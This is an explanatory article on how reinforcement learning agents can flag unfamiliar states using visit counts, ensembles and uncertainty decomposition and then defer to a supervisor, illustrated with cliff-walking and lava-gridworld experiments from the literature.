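# Flagging unfamiliar states as a safeguard for reinforcement learning agents

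## How an agent can flag a state it does not know

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Its training covers only some of the situations it will later meet. A warehouse robot may come across a kind of obstacle that was absent from its training, or a vehicle trained on daytime images may have to drive at night. Agents often behave unpredictably when the conditions they work in differ from those they trained in, a difference called distribution shift.

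As a safeguard, an agent can measure at every step how little it knows about its current state. If the measure crosses a set threshold, the agent flags the state and acts more cautiously than it usually would. This safeguard can fail if the measure doesn't detect the agent's ignorance, or if the cautious response does more harm than good.

### States, actions and returns

The agent interacts with its surroundings, called the environment, in time steps. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. One step later it receives a number, called the reward, and a new state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, illustrates this loop with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot's state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for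 someone to bring one, or, when its charge is low, go back to its base. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3.

The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one complete run of the task, such as a game or a trip through a maze. Later rewards often count for less. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, the return is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and it generally gives a probability for each action in each state.

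The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and follows its policy from then on. Suppose an agent searching for cans on a low battery drains the battery one time in four, for a reward of −3, and otherwise collects two cans on average, for a reward of 2. The expected reward for that step is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and the Q-value adds the expected discounted rewards from later steps. Many agents learn a Q-value for every action and take the action with the highest one.

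Nothing in this loop lets the agent decline to act. In a small problem, it can keep a table of average returns, where the entry for a state it has never visited keeps its initial value. Most real problems have far too many states for a table, so a neural network estimates the values instead. A network computes an output for any input of the right format. Given a camera image unlike anything in training, it still produces a Q-value for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. *XQCfD* (2026), a paper on agents that start from demonstrations, points out that a network's behaviour outside its training data is undefined.

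The agent's output also gives no sign that a state is unfamiliar, so a designer who wants a flag has to add one. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) notes that the deep Q-network, a widely used type of agent, gives only an average value for each action and no measure of uncertainty. Other common agents, which output action probabilities directly, are provably overconfident on extreme inputs if they use standard networks.

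### Chance and ignorance

An agent can be unsure of an outcome for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, and more experience does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or training, which more experience would reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give a coin flip as the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might assign even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

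The can-collecting robot faces both kinds of uncertainty. When a search on a low battery has a one-in-four chance of draining it, the uncertainty about how the next search will end is aleatoric, and it remains even if the robot has the exact figure. If the robot has searched on a low battery only twice, it also has epistemic uncertainty, because two searches are too few to distinguish a one-in-four chance from a one-in-two chance.

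Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that the distinction between missing knowledge and chance may be irrelevant for an agent that must decide at once. It starts to matter when the agent can refuse or postpone the decision. A supervisor can supply missing knowledge but cannot predict a fair coin toss, so flagging a state only because its outcome is random will often waste the supervisor's time. The cliff-walking case covers the formulas that separate the two.

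The usual definition should specify that "more experience" means experience of the right kind. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which all the training data come from one place, where outcomes are coin flips, but the prediction concerns another, where a hidden bit fixes the outcome. No amount of data from the first place reduces the uncertainty about the second, yet a single observation from the second removes it. Similarly, another million episodes on the same training levels may teach an agent nothing about a state those levels do not contain, whereas a supervisor who has seen such states can help immediately.

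### How to compute a signal

The most direct signal is a count of how often the agent has visited each state, or taken each action in each state. The agent treats a low count as a sign that the state or action is unfamiliar. This works in a gridworld, a small test environment where the agent moves between the squares of a grid. It fails when states rarely repeat, as with camera images, because almost every state then has a count of zero. *Quantile of Means* (2026), a paper on exploration, calls such counts infeasible in high-dimensional or continuous environments and uses an ensemble instead.

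An ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same task, and the agent uses their disagreement as a signal that a state is unfamiliar. Each model predicts the return of an action, and the agent computes the variance of the predictions, which is their average squared distance from the mean. If five models predict 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the mean is 10 and the variance is 2. If they predict 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18, the mean is still 10 but the variance is 32, so an agent that used only the mean would treat the two cases alike.

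Ensembles rely on training to make the models agree where there are data while leaving them free to differ elsewhere, but this is only a tendency. Charpentier and colleagues note that a finite ensemble is not guaranteed to give meaningful uncertainty on extreme inputs, and that each extra member requires more computation. Young proves that disagreement can reflect the training procedure instead of real ignorance. Under one kind of training, the disagreement shrinks to zero while the ignorance remains. Under another, it equals noise left over from the models' random starting points, and a training setting determines its scale.

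An agent can also use the spread of its policy's own action probabilities, which takes less computation and needs no second model. An agent that gives one action a probability of 97% appears more certain than one that gives four actions 25% each. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested five versions of this signal. These were the probability of the most likely action, the probability of the action the agent draws, the raw network score behind each of those two probabilities, and entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. However, probabilities can also spread when nothing is wrong. For example, a robot facing a pillar may be evenly split between passing left and passing right because both are fine.

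Finally, a separate detector can score how unusual each new observation is, without using the agent's choice. The designer trains it on observations from the agent's training. Trinh and colleagues used Deep SVDD, which learns a compact region containing the ordinary observations and gives higher scores to observations outside it. They applied it to both the raw image and the agent's internal representation of it. Other detectors compress each observation and rebuild it, and are expected to rebuild unfamiliar ones poorly.

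All four signals concern how unfamiliar a state is, not how dangerous it is. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review of methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) criticise studies that conflate the two. An autonomous system can operate safely in an unknown situation, and an agent can be in danger at a cliff edge it has visited many times.

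### From threshold to response

The agent raises a flag when a signal crosses a chosen threshold. Trinh and colleagues ran the trained agent in its training environment, recorded the signal at every time step and used percentiles of those values as thresholds. With the threshold at the 20th percentile of the top action probability, the flag fires whenever that probability is lower than it was on at least 80% of the recorded steps. This method is convenient because it needs no examples of danger, but without them it gives no measure of how much danger the flag will catch.

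An agent that can predict where its actions lead may avoid unfamiliar states before it enters them. Either the agent gives these states a low value, or a filter blocks the actions that lead to them. But the agent gets less done as a result. In robot experiments in *When World Models Lie* (2026), a filter that treated unfamiliar states as unsafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled the robot and left the task unfinished.

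The other responses apply once the agent is already in the flagged state. In each, the agent abstains, meaning it declines to choose an action. A simple, trusted fallback policy, such as braking, may take over, usually with some loss of performance. Or the agent may stop altogether. Stopping suits a robot vacuum cleaner better than a car in the fast lane, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

The remaining option is to escalate, which means passing the decision to a supervisor, either a person or another AI system. The supervisor is also called a mentor, an expert or an oracle in the literature. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up in which the agent and the supervisor take turns controlling the same body. A separate coordination policy decides at every time step which of them acts, so it also decides when control returns to the agent.

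### When asking pays

Chow's classic 1970 rule for abstaining assigns a fixed penalty to declining to answer. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for abstaining, the system should answer only when its best answer has at least a 90% chance of being right. When the agent can ask a supervisor, the rule must also account for the supervisor's mistakes. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) state the rule from the literature on deferral, which is that the agent should ask when its expected loss exceeds the supervisor's expected loss plus the penalty for asking.

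Suppose an error adds a loss of 100 and a request adds a loss of 2. The expected loss is then 100 times the agent's error rate if it acts alone, and 2 plus 100 times the supervisor's error rate if it asks.

| Agent's error rate | Supervisor's error rate | Loss if the agent acts | Loss if it asks | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Ask |
| 2% | 1% | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Act |
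| 10% | 10% | 10 | 10 + 2 = 12 | Act |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 50 + 2 = 52 | Act |

With these prices, asking is worthwhile only if the supervisor's error rate is more than two percentage points below the agent's. A supervisor who errs 1% of the time is worth asking once the agent's error rate passes 3%. If the supervisor errs as often as the agent, asking is never worthwhile, however uncertain the agent is. The last row shows the most extreme case. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives an equivalent condition, that a query is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee.

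The value of a flag depends on the gap between the agent's error rate and the supervisor's. The agent has no measure of either rate in a new state, so it uses its own uncertainty as a proxy for the gap. This proxy is reasonable if the supervisor is reliably good in the states that trigger the flag, but poor if, for example, the fog that makes the agent uncertain also obscures the supervisor's camera feed.

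Lin and colleagues point out that in a sequence of decisions, one irreversible action can rule out every good continuation, so help is most valuable before the agent takes such an action. The loss in the rule therefore has to cover the rest of the episode. For a catastrophe, an error that cannot be corrected later, this loss may be so large that asking for help is worthwhile even at a very low error rate, provided the supervisor would do better.

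### How to measure a flag

The ask rate is the share of time steps on which the agent asks for help. It roughly measures how much of the supervisor's time the agent takes up. Most comparisons begin with it because any agent can look safe if it asks constantly.

A missed danger is a state in which the agent needed help but did not flag it. A false alarm is a flag in a state the agent would have handled. Moving the threshold reduces one but increases the other, so Hodge and colleagues recommend that designers require a specific false alarm rate at a specific detection rate, rather than just asking for a robust detector.

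Because dangerous states are usually rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones even when the false-alarm rate is low. In 1,000 time steps of which 10 are dangerous, a detector that catches 90% of the dangers and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other steps will catch 9 dangers and raise about 50 false alarms. The agent then asks for help on roughly 6% of steps, and about five in six requests are needless. Using the figures above, the 59 requests lose only 118 in total, while the 9 dangers would have lost up to 900 if the agent had failed in each. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), a paper on industrial process control, describes a similar imbalance in deciding whether to put a trained controller to work: a wrong go-ahead can cause safety violations, while abstaining only means using the fallback. This calculation doesn't account for the fact that a person who answers fifty needless requests may stop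 paying attention to the next one.

Trinh and colleagues plot performance against ask rate, which lets them compare signals without setting a penalty for each request for help. Each threshold gives one point on the curve. The ask rate runs from zero, where the agent works alone, to 100%, where the supervisor does everything. A signal is better than another if it achieves higher performance at the same ask rate, and the area under the curve summarizes performance across ask rates in one number. The natural baseline is an agent that asks at random, with a fixed probability at every step. If a signal does no better than this, there is no evidence that it picks out the right moments to ask.

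For every step the supervisor controls, Danesh and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a fraction α of the supervisor's average reward per step. If the supervisor earns 10 over 100 steps, its average is 0.1, so at α = 0.5 each step of help reduces the reward by 0.05. At α = 1, an agent that hands over the whole task earns about zero. Danesh and colleagues vary α and measure the area under the curve of return against α, so a policy's score depends on how well it does across a range of penalties, not just at one favorable setting.

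## Cliff walking: chance, ignorance and the edge of the grid

Cliff walking, from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* by Sutton and Barto (2018), is a gridworld in which an agent has to get past a cliff without stepping off it. Researchers often use it to compare cautious agents with less cautious ones. It is not a good test of a flag for unfamiliar states, even though it has one obvious danger in a fixed place. After training, the edge is among the most familiar places on the grid, so the flag does not fire there.

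### The task and the cost of exploring

In the usual software version, Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, the grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, the goal is in the bottom-right corner, and the ten squares between them are the cliff. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Each step gives a reward of −1, but a step into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start without ending the episode.

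The shortest path goes up one square, right eleven and down one, which takes 13 steps and gives a return of −13 without discounting. It runs directly above the cliff. The path along the top row stays as far from the cliff as possible and takes 17 steps, only four more than the shortest path.

Nothing in this environment is random, so an agent that has learned the shortest path and always follows it never falls. Agents fall because they explore. Under the common ε-greedy rule, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. If ε is 0.1, the agent randomly picks each of the four actions 2.5% of the time, so on every square above the cliff it has a 2.5% chance of stepping off.

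Over the ten squares, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. An agent that falls has to start again and may fall again, so it averages about 0.29 falls for each successful crossing. That costs about 29 in reward, compared with 4 for the detour along the top row. (The start square adds a further 2.5% on either path, because a random step to the right goes straight into the cliff.)

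### Why Q-learning takes the edge and SARSA does not

Q-learning and SARSA are two standard methods for learning Q-values. In both, the agent compares its old Q-value with a target after each step, then moves the Q-value part of the way towards the target. The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, but the two methods value the next state differently. Shahrooei and Baheri (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the two rules, which amount to these targets:

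- Q-learning: r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a)
- SARSA: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent takes there. Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best action next, while SARSA uses the action the agent takes, even if it is random.

Suppose the agent steps onto an edge square five steps from the goal, there is no discounting, and the Q-values are exact for an agent that never explores. Moving right is then worth −5, and moving up or left is worth −7. Moving down is worth −113, which is 100 for the fall and 13 for the walk from the start. Q-learning adds the step's reward of −1 to the highest value, −5, to get a target of −6. The SARSA target is usually −6 as well, but one time in forty the next action is down and the target is −114. Averaged over all four actions, the SARSA target is about −8.8.

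The same kind of loss arises on every edge square, so SARSA's values there fall until the longer path has the higher value. Q-learning leaves the loss out, so the edge path keeps its value of −13.

In Sutton and Barto's experiment, which Drake University's *RL q learning* reproduces, the agent acted at random 10% of the time (ε = 0.1). Q-learning learned the path along the edge, and SARSA learned a path through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning's policy was better when followed without random actions, but it earned less reward during training because those actions occasionally sent the agent off the cliff. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) found the same difference in routes with 30% random actions. If the agent gradually explores less, both methods end up on the edge path.

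Q-learning and Expected SARSA can behave differently even without a severe penalty for falling. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) set the penalty at only 5 steps' worth of reward. Q-learning still tended to walk along the edge, while Expected SARSA, which averages over the possible next actions instead of using the one taken, quickly learned to avoid it.

SARSA's caution comes from an accurate estimate of how often the agent will act at random, not from missing knowledge about the cliff. The agent needs plenty of experience with falls before it learns to keep away, whereas a flag for unfamiliar states would have to make it cautious where it has little experience.

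### Separating chance from ignorance

Wind makes the task harder, because the agent can fall even when it chooses the right action. An agent on a windy edge may be unsure of its return because gusts are random, or because it has rarely been there. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to measure these two sources of uncertainty separately.

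The method starts with a network that estimates the whole distribution of an action's returns, not just their average. The network outputs N quantiles, each of which is the value that a given share of the returns falls below. With N = 3, these are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles.

The network learns a quantile by training with an asymmetric penalty. For the 75th percentile, the penalty for an estimate that is too low is three times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount, so the estimate settles where three-quarters of the returns lie below it.

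The spread of the quantiles is a workable measure of chance where the network has plenty of data. Elsewhere the network's outputs are partly arbitrary, which can also spread the quantiles out. Clements and colleagues prove that the variance of a single network's quantiles overstates aleatoric uncertainty on average whenever the data leave the shape of the distribution uncertain.

The remedy is to consider many networks that all fit the data. If yᵢ is a network's estimate of quantile i, the definitions are:

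- Epistemic uncertainty: the average over i of [the variance of yᵢ across networks]
- Aleatoric uncertainty: the variance over i of [the average of yᵢ across networks]

To measure epistemic uncertainty, the method calculates how much each quantile varies across the networks and averages the results. To measure aleatoric uncertainty, it averages each quantile across the networks and calculates how spread out those averages are. The two add up exactly to the total variance across networks and quantiles. This total is entirely epistemic when there is no data and becomes entirely aleatoric as the amount of data grows without limit.

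To save computation, Clements and colleagues use only two networks, A and B. They train both on the same targets, but with a procedure that lets the networks differ where data are scarce, as if each were a random draw from the networks that fit. The estimates then become:

- Epistemic: ½ × the average over i of (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)²
- Aleatoric: the covariance of Aᵢ and Bᵢ over i

The factor of one half is there because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw. The covariance is high when both networks give low values for the same quantiles and high values for the same quantiles, so it measures only the spread they share. The invented figures below show how this works with three quantiles.

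| Situation | Network A | Network B | Variance of A alone | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, no wind | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar, windy | 2, 6, 10 | 2, 6, 10 | 10.7 | 0 | 10.7 |
| Unfamiliar | 1, 9, 5 | 6, 6, 3 | 10.7 | 6.3 | 0 |

Network A alone gives the same variance in the windy state and the unfamiliar one. Only the comparison with B separates them. (The quantiles in the last row are out of order, which can happen where a network has had no data to train on.)

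Two networks can still agree by accident, for example if both overestimate every quantile. The epistemic estimate will then probably be too low, and a flag based on it could miss an unfamiliar state. Clements and colleagues checked for this kind of correlation on a simple prediction problem. The outputs of a network with only 10 neurons per layer were strongly correlated and gave poor uncertainty estimates, but with 100 neurons per layer the estimates came close to those from an ensemble of 20 networks.

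Disagreement between the networks is also limited as a safety flag because, in reinforcement learning, they train on one-step targets. Their disagreement therefore measures uncertainty about the target rather than the total return. Clements and colleagues say this is still enough to identify actions the agent has rarely tried. But it may give little warning when a well-practised step leads towards a part of the grid that the agent barely knows.

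### The windy ledge

Clements and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 2 rows and 5 columns. The agent receives a reward of −1 per step and 10 for reaching the goal. On the ledge above the cliff, a gust has a 5% chance of knocking the agent off, after which the environment restarts. The ledge path has an expected return of 4.8. The safe path always returns 4, so an agent that avoids the wind gives up a sixth of its expected return.

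They compared four agents, each trained 30 times from different random starting points. All four quickly learned to reach the goal, but they differed in how often they fell during training:

- QR-DQN, a standard agent that learns quantiles and explores with the ε-greedy rule, fell most. It took the ledge path and also made random moves.
- A risk-neutral version of their own agent, UA-DQN, also took the ledge path but did not explore with the ε-greedy rule. It fell only because of its choice of path.
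- A risk-averse version that used the variance of a single set of quantiles learned the safe path, but slowly, and fell more often before it did.
- A risk-averse version that used the covariance estimate fell least.

The gap between the last two agents shows that separating the uncertainties helps in practice. Early in training, a single network's quantiles may be spread out on the safe path only because the agent has little data there. Penalizing that spread makes the safe path look risky too, so the agent takes longer to tell the paths apart.

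None of these agents uses epistemic uncertainty as a warning. For each action, UA-DQN subtracts a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty from the action's value, then draws a random number around the result, with a spread that grows with epistemic uncertainty. It takes the action with the highest draw. Suppose one action has a value of 5 and no epistemic uncertainty, and another has a value of 4 with a standard deviation of 2. An agent that ignored uncertainty would never choose the second action, but UA-DQN chooses it about 31% of the time.

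This is the opposite of a safety flag, since the agent is more likely to try an action it knows little about. That makes sense during training, when the agent needs to find out what unfamiliar actions do. On MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, UA-DQN clearly outperformed the other agents, and roughly 10–20% of its actions were still exploratory at the end of training.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) trained agents on a version of the cliff walking task using random network distillation, which gives an agent extra reward for reaching states it has seldom seen. A designer could use this measure of unfamiliarity to attract an agent to unfamiliar states in a simulator and to hold it back from them after release, when mistakes do more harm.

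Shahrooei and Baheri also tested a cautious agent on a version of cliff walking with traps. Their agent gives each action a risk score and subtracts a multiple of it from the Q-value. In their worked example, ordinary SARSA picks an action with a Q-value of 0.4 and a risk score of 0.62. The cautious agent subtracts half the risk score, which lowers that action's value to about 0.09, so it prefers an action with a Q-value of 0.3 and a risk score of 0.37. Shahrooei and Baheri say they address aleatoric uncertainty, so this agent too avoids risk that comes from chance rather than from its own ignorance.

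### A flag in the middle of an empty grid

*Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (Festor, Luise and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formulas to show people where an agent lacks data. It tests the formulas on two grids before applying them to intensive-care records.

The first environment was a 7 by 7 grid with no randomness. The agent learned from a replay buffer, a store of its past steps. Festor and colleagues added steps from the central square to the buffer only 1% of the time, so the agent had very little data about that square. The central square showed high epistemic uncertainty, while aleatoric uncertainty was small and nearly uniform. This is good evidence that the measure detects missing data, but not that it detects danger, because the central square was as harmless as the squares around it.

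The other grid had 2 rows, 6 columns and a cliff between the start and the goal. Along the edge, wind had a 20% chance of pushing the agent down, whatever action it chose. Aleatoric uncertainty was higher where the wind had more influence on the return, and it declined towards the goal, where the agent had fewer chances left to fall. Epistemic uncertainty was higher in the top-right squares, which the agent had visited less often because it tended to fall before reaching them.

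If the cliff fills the four squares between start and goal, a direct walk along the edge ends in a fall about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), and only about half of all walks reach the last edge square. An agent that stopped where its epistemic uncertainty was highest would therefore walk past most of the cliff before stopping. Festor and colleagues displayed the uncertainties as colours on a map, but did not set a threshold or test a change in the agent's behaviour.

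### Counting visits at the edge

A visit count has the same problem on the standard grid. Suppose a Q-learning agent trains for several thousand episodes and settles on the edge path. By the end, each edge square has about 5,000 visits. The top-right corner has 40, all from early exploration. The designer flags any square with fewer than 100 visits.

If the agent later reaches the top-right corner, the flag fires and the agent asks its supervisor for help. It doesn't need help there, because the goal is three steps straight down and no single step from the corner leads into the cliff. But the flag does not fire on the edge, where one wrong step carries a penalty of 100.

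Changing the threshold does not help. The flag would fire on the edge only if the threshold were above 5,000 visits, but then it would also fire on nearly every other square, and the ask rate would be close to 100%. An ensemble has the same weakness if its members have all trained on thousands of steps along the edge, because their predictions there will agree.

A flag based on aleatoric uncertainty could fire on a windy edge, but asking a supervisor for help would be useful only if the supervisor chose a safer route. An agent that has learned how risky the edge is can choose that route by itself, as the risk-averse agents of Clements and colleagues did.

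A flag also wouldn't do much good early in training, because visit counts are low everywhere and every square would be flagged. An agent that avoided all flagged squares would never learn to cross the grid.

The standard cliff-walking task has almost no room for an unfamiliar state. In *QnRL* (2026), a paper on quantum reinforcement learning, the agent receives a list of 48 numbers in which a single 1 marks its square. It chooses an action in only 37 of the 48 squares, because the ten cliff squares send it back and the goal ends the episode. Training with some exploration can cover all 37, and a test on the same grid then cannot produce a new one. The benchmark therefore tests how an agent handles risk from its own exploration and, if there is wind, risk from chance.

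### Versions with changing wind and ice

Randomness alone does not test unfamiliarity if the agent trains and works under the same rules. In the slippery version that EnvPool's *toy text* describes, each move goes in the intended direction or one of the two perpendicular directions, each with probability one third. An agent that tries to move right along the edge steps off the cliff one time in three. If it tries to move up, it may slip left or right but never down. It can learn all this in training, just as it can learn the constant 10% downward drift in the windy grid of *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

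A better test changes the rules after training. In *NS-Gym*, Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025) lowered the probability that a move goes as intended to 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4 without telling the agents. A double deep Q-network, which kept using what it had learned, averaged −287, −1,018 and −1,743 respectively. AlphaZero, which combines a trained network with a search over future moves, scored 64, 7 and −544.

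This is a distribution shift, but a visit count would miss it because the agent stands on the same 37 squares as before. Only the effects of its actions have changed. To detect the shift, the agent has to compare where it expected to land with where it landed, and at the cliff edge the first mismatch may be a fall.

NS-Gym can also notify the agent of a change. In tests where the probability declined step by step, notification improved the Q-network's average score on cliff walking from −360 to −138. AlphaZero scored about the same either way, and a risk-averse planner did worse with notification (−933) than without it (−708). Keplinger and colleagues conclude that notification generally helps across their environments, but on the cliff the benefit depended on how the agent used the information. Because the software acts as the monitor that detects changes, the experiment tests how well an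 agent responds to a flag, not whether it can raise one.

Two variants from 2026 also come close to testing unfamiliarity, but each leaves out a necessary part. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) uses a 5 by 7 grid that is either calm or has wind from one of four directions, which moves the agent an extra square 25% of the time. The designer prepares a few policies and picks one after learning which wind applies, so the agent has nothing to detect. The agent also cannot fall, because the cliff squares act as obstacles it cannot enter, and bad wind only delays it.

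In *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026) kept the penalty for falling off the cliff, set at 50, and added hidden weather. In clear weather, the path along the edge is fairly safe. In icy weather, six squares near the cliff become slippery, and a route through the upper rows is often better. A model has to predict from noisy weather readings how slippery the grid is, and a planner then chooses the route. On average, clear weather makes up 15 in 18 of the training examples and a weather type called ice-mid only 1 in 18, but all the tests use ice-mid.

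Zhao and colleagues deliberately centred the readings for ice-mid on the same values as those for clear weather, which spoils an otherwise good test for a flag. A detector that scored the readings would struggle to tell the rare, dangerous condition from the common, safe one. The agent can still hedge. In an earlier configuration of the experiment, a standard method trained only for accurate predictions earned an average of 14.75 less return than the best policy for the true weather. The best method trained for good decisions earned 7.21 less.

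Cliff walking can test a flag only if the agent can observe something that was absent from its training. A designer could add a reading of the ground surface to the state, train the agent only on dry ground, and then test it on ice and fresh paint. Both surfaces would be new to the agent, but only the ice would be dangerous, so the test would measure false alarms as well as missed dangers. The agent would also need a useful response to the flag, such as asking a supervisor who knows the surfaces or switching to a fallback policy that follows the top row.

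Suppose ice makes the agent slip off each edge square 5% of the time. The agent then has a 40% chance of falling on each attempt to cross the ten squares, and it averages about 0.67 falls per completed crossing, which lowers its return by about 67. Suppose also that it flags every new surface, taking a penalty of 2 for a supervisor to lead it along the top row, which adds four steps. Flagging then raises the return by about 61 on ice and lowers it by 6 on paint, so it improves the average return if at least one new surface in eleven is ice.

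## Lava gridworlds: what happens when the map changes

Cliff walking uses the same grid for training and testing, so a trained agent meets nothing new. In a lava gridworld, the designer changes the map after training but keeps the rules. Lava still ends the episode and the goal still earns a reward, but either may have moved. Researchers use these grids to test whether an agent can avoid lava in new places, and whether asking for help prevents deaths.

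### The lava world and the island

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents a set of small environments that each isolate one safety problem. In the two that are relevant to unfamiliar states, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

In the lava world, the agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge of safe squares. It trains on a single map, and in the test the bridge is one cell higher or lower. Leike and colleagues deliberately avoided training on a wide range of maps, because the test map would then not be unusual. They suggest two kinds of solution. The agent can check where the lava is at every step and steer around it, or it can follow the path that stays farthest from the lava on the training map. They also mention that better uncertainty estimates might help, but they did not test a flag for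 unfamiliar states.

In island navigation, a robot has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water, which would break it. At every step it receives its distance from the nearest water. The robot should avoid this mistake throughout training, not just at the end.

Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent agents for 1 million time steps each: Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network, and A2C, which learns action probabilities directly. On the changed lava map, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. On the island, both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither agent used the distance reading, because neither method could use it as a constraint.

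These averages combine two different failures, falling into the lava and getting stuck. An agent that falls into the lava loses 50 points plus one for each step taken, so an agent that falls on its second move scores −52. An agent that stays stuck against a wall for all 100 steps scores −100. Getting stuck scores worse than dying, although a stuck agent can usually be rescued. A test of a safeguard should therefore count deaths separately from the return.

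### A map on which every state is new

Leike and colleagues' agents receive the whole map as a grid of numeric codes, one for each cell. When the bridge moves, every observation on the test map therefore differs from every observation in training, even at the start square, where the agent is in no danger.

A flag based on visit counts would therefore fire at every step, and the supervisor would have to do the whole task. At the cliff, the same kind of flag never fires where the agent needs help. A useful signal has to flag only the few squares where the change affects what the agent should do and treat the rest of the new map as familiar.

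The benchmark's rules also limit what a flag can do. Leike and colleagues allow the agent to ask a human for advice, but say it should get no feedback on its behaviour in the test environment. That seems to rule out a supervisor who corrects the agent on the changed map. As designed, the lava world tests whether an agent can generalise from one map to another, and testing escalation requires relaxing the no-feedback rule.

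### Learning from a few maps

An agent that trains on several maps has a better chance of learning that lava is dangerous wherever it appears. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested how well this works when the number of maps is limited. Each map is a 5 by 5 grid with one lava cell and one goal. The agent gets +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for the lava and 0 if it reaches neither within 50 steps. It sees the whole map in the Full version, but in the Reveal version it sees only a 3 by 3 area around itself and uncovers the map as it moves.

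After training, the agent has one episode on each new map. Kenton and colleagues count running out of time as an acceptable failure and touching the lava as a catastrophe. They report the share of maps solved separately from the share that end in catastrophe, which avoids the problem with the average return in the lava world.

Kenton and colleagues compared an ordinary deep Q-network with several modified versions. One was an ensemble of nine networks, which averages the nine Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest average. Suppose eight networks give a step into the lava a Q-value of −0.8 and the ninth gives it 0.9. The ninth network might take that step if it acted alone, but the average is about −0.6, so the ensemble is likely to choose another action. Their paper includes a real case in which one of the nine networks would have walked into the lava and the ensemble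 did not.

Another version added a classifier of dangerous actions, called a blocker. It works as follows:

1. During training, the agent stores every state and action, with a label for whether the action led to a catastrophe.
2. After training, a separate network learns from these records to predict the probability of a catastrophe.
3. On a new map, the blocker checks the agent's preferred action and rejects it if the probability is above a threshold, such as 0.5.
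4. The agent then proposes its next-best action. If the blocker rejects every action, the episode ends.

All the agents trained until they stopped improving on their training maps, but none was perfect on new ones. Even after training on 1,000 maps, the ordinary network walked into lava on some new ones. Most of the modified versions had fewer catastrophes, even when trained on very few maps.

With more than 100 training maps, however, the agent with a blocker solved fewer new maps than the ordinary network. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the blocker raised too many false alarms and ended episodes the agent could have completed.

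Agents solved more maps in the Full version than in Reveal, but the catastrophe rates were similar. One likely reason is that the agent can only enter lava from a neighbouring square, and its 3 by 3 view always includes the squares around it. Seeing the rest of the map helps the agent find the goal but adds little information about whether its next step would be fatal.

Neither safeguard flags unfamiliar states. The ensemble acts on the average of its members and does not stop or ask for help when they disagree. The blocker is trained to detect danger, which is closer to what a designer wants, but it learned from the same few maps as the agent. If those maps never had lava next to the goal, for example, both the agent and the blocker may misjudge that arrangement.

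### Predicting a fall in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin at the right end of a level. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava. They trained five agents separately on each of four sets of 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels, then combined the five by majority vote or by averaging their outputs. Neither method clearly reduced catastrophes on new levels compared with a single agent, apart from a slight improvement with 10 training levels.

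Kenton and colleagues suspect that timing explains why CoinRun differs from the gridworld. In the gridworld, the fatal action comes one step before the lava, so blocking that action is enough. In CoinRun, the fatal action is a jump that lands the agent in the lava several steps later, and the agent can't change course in the air.

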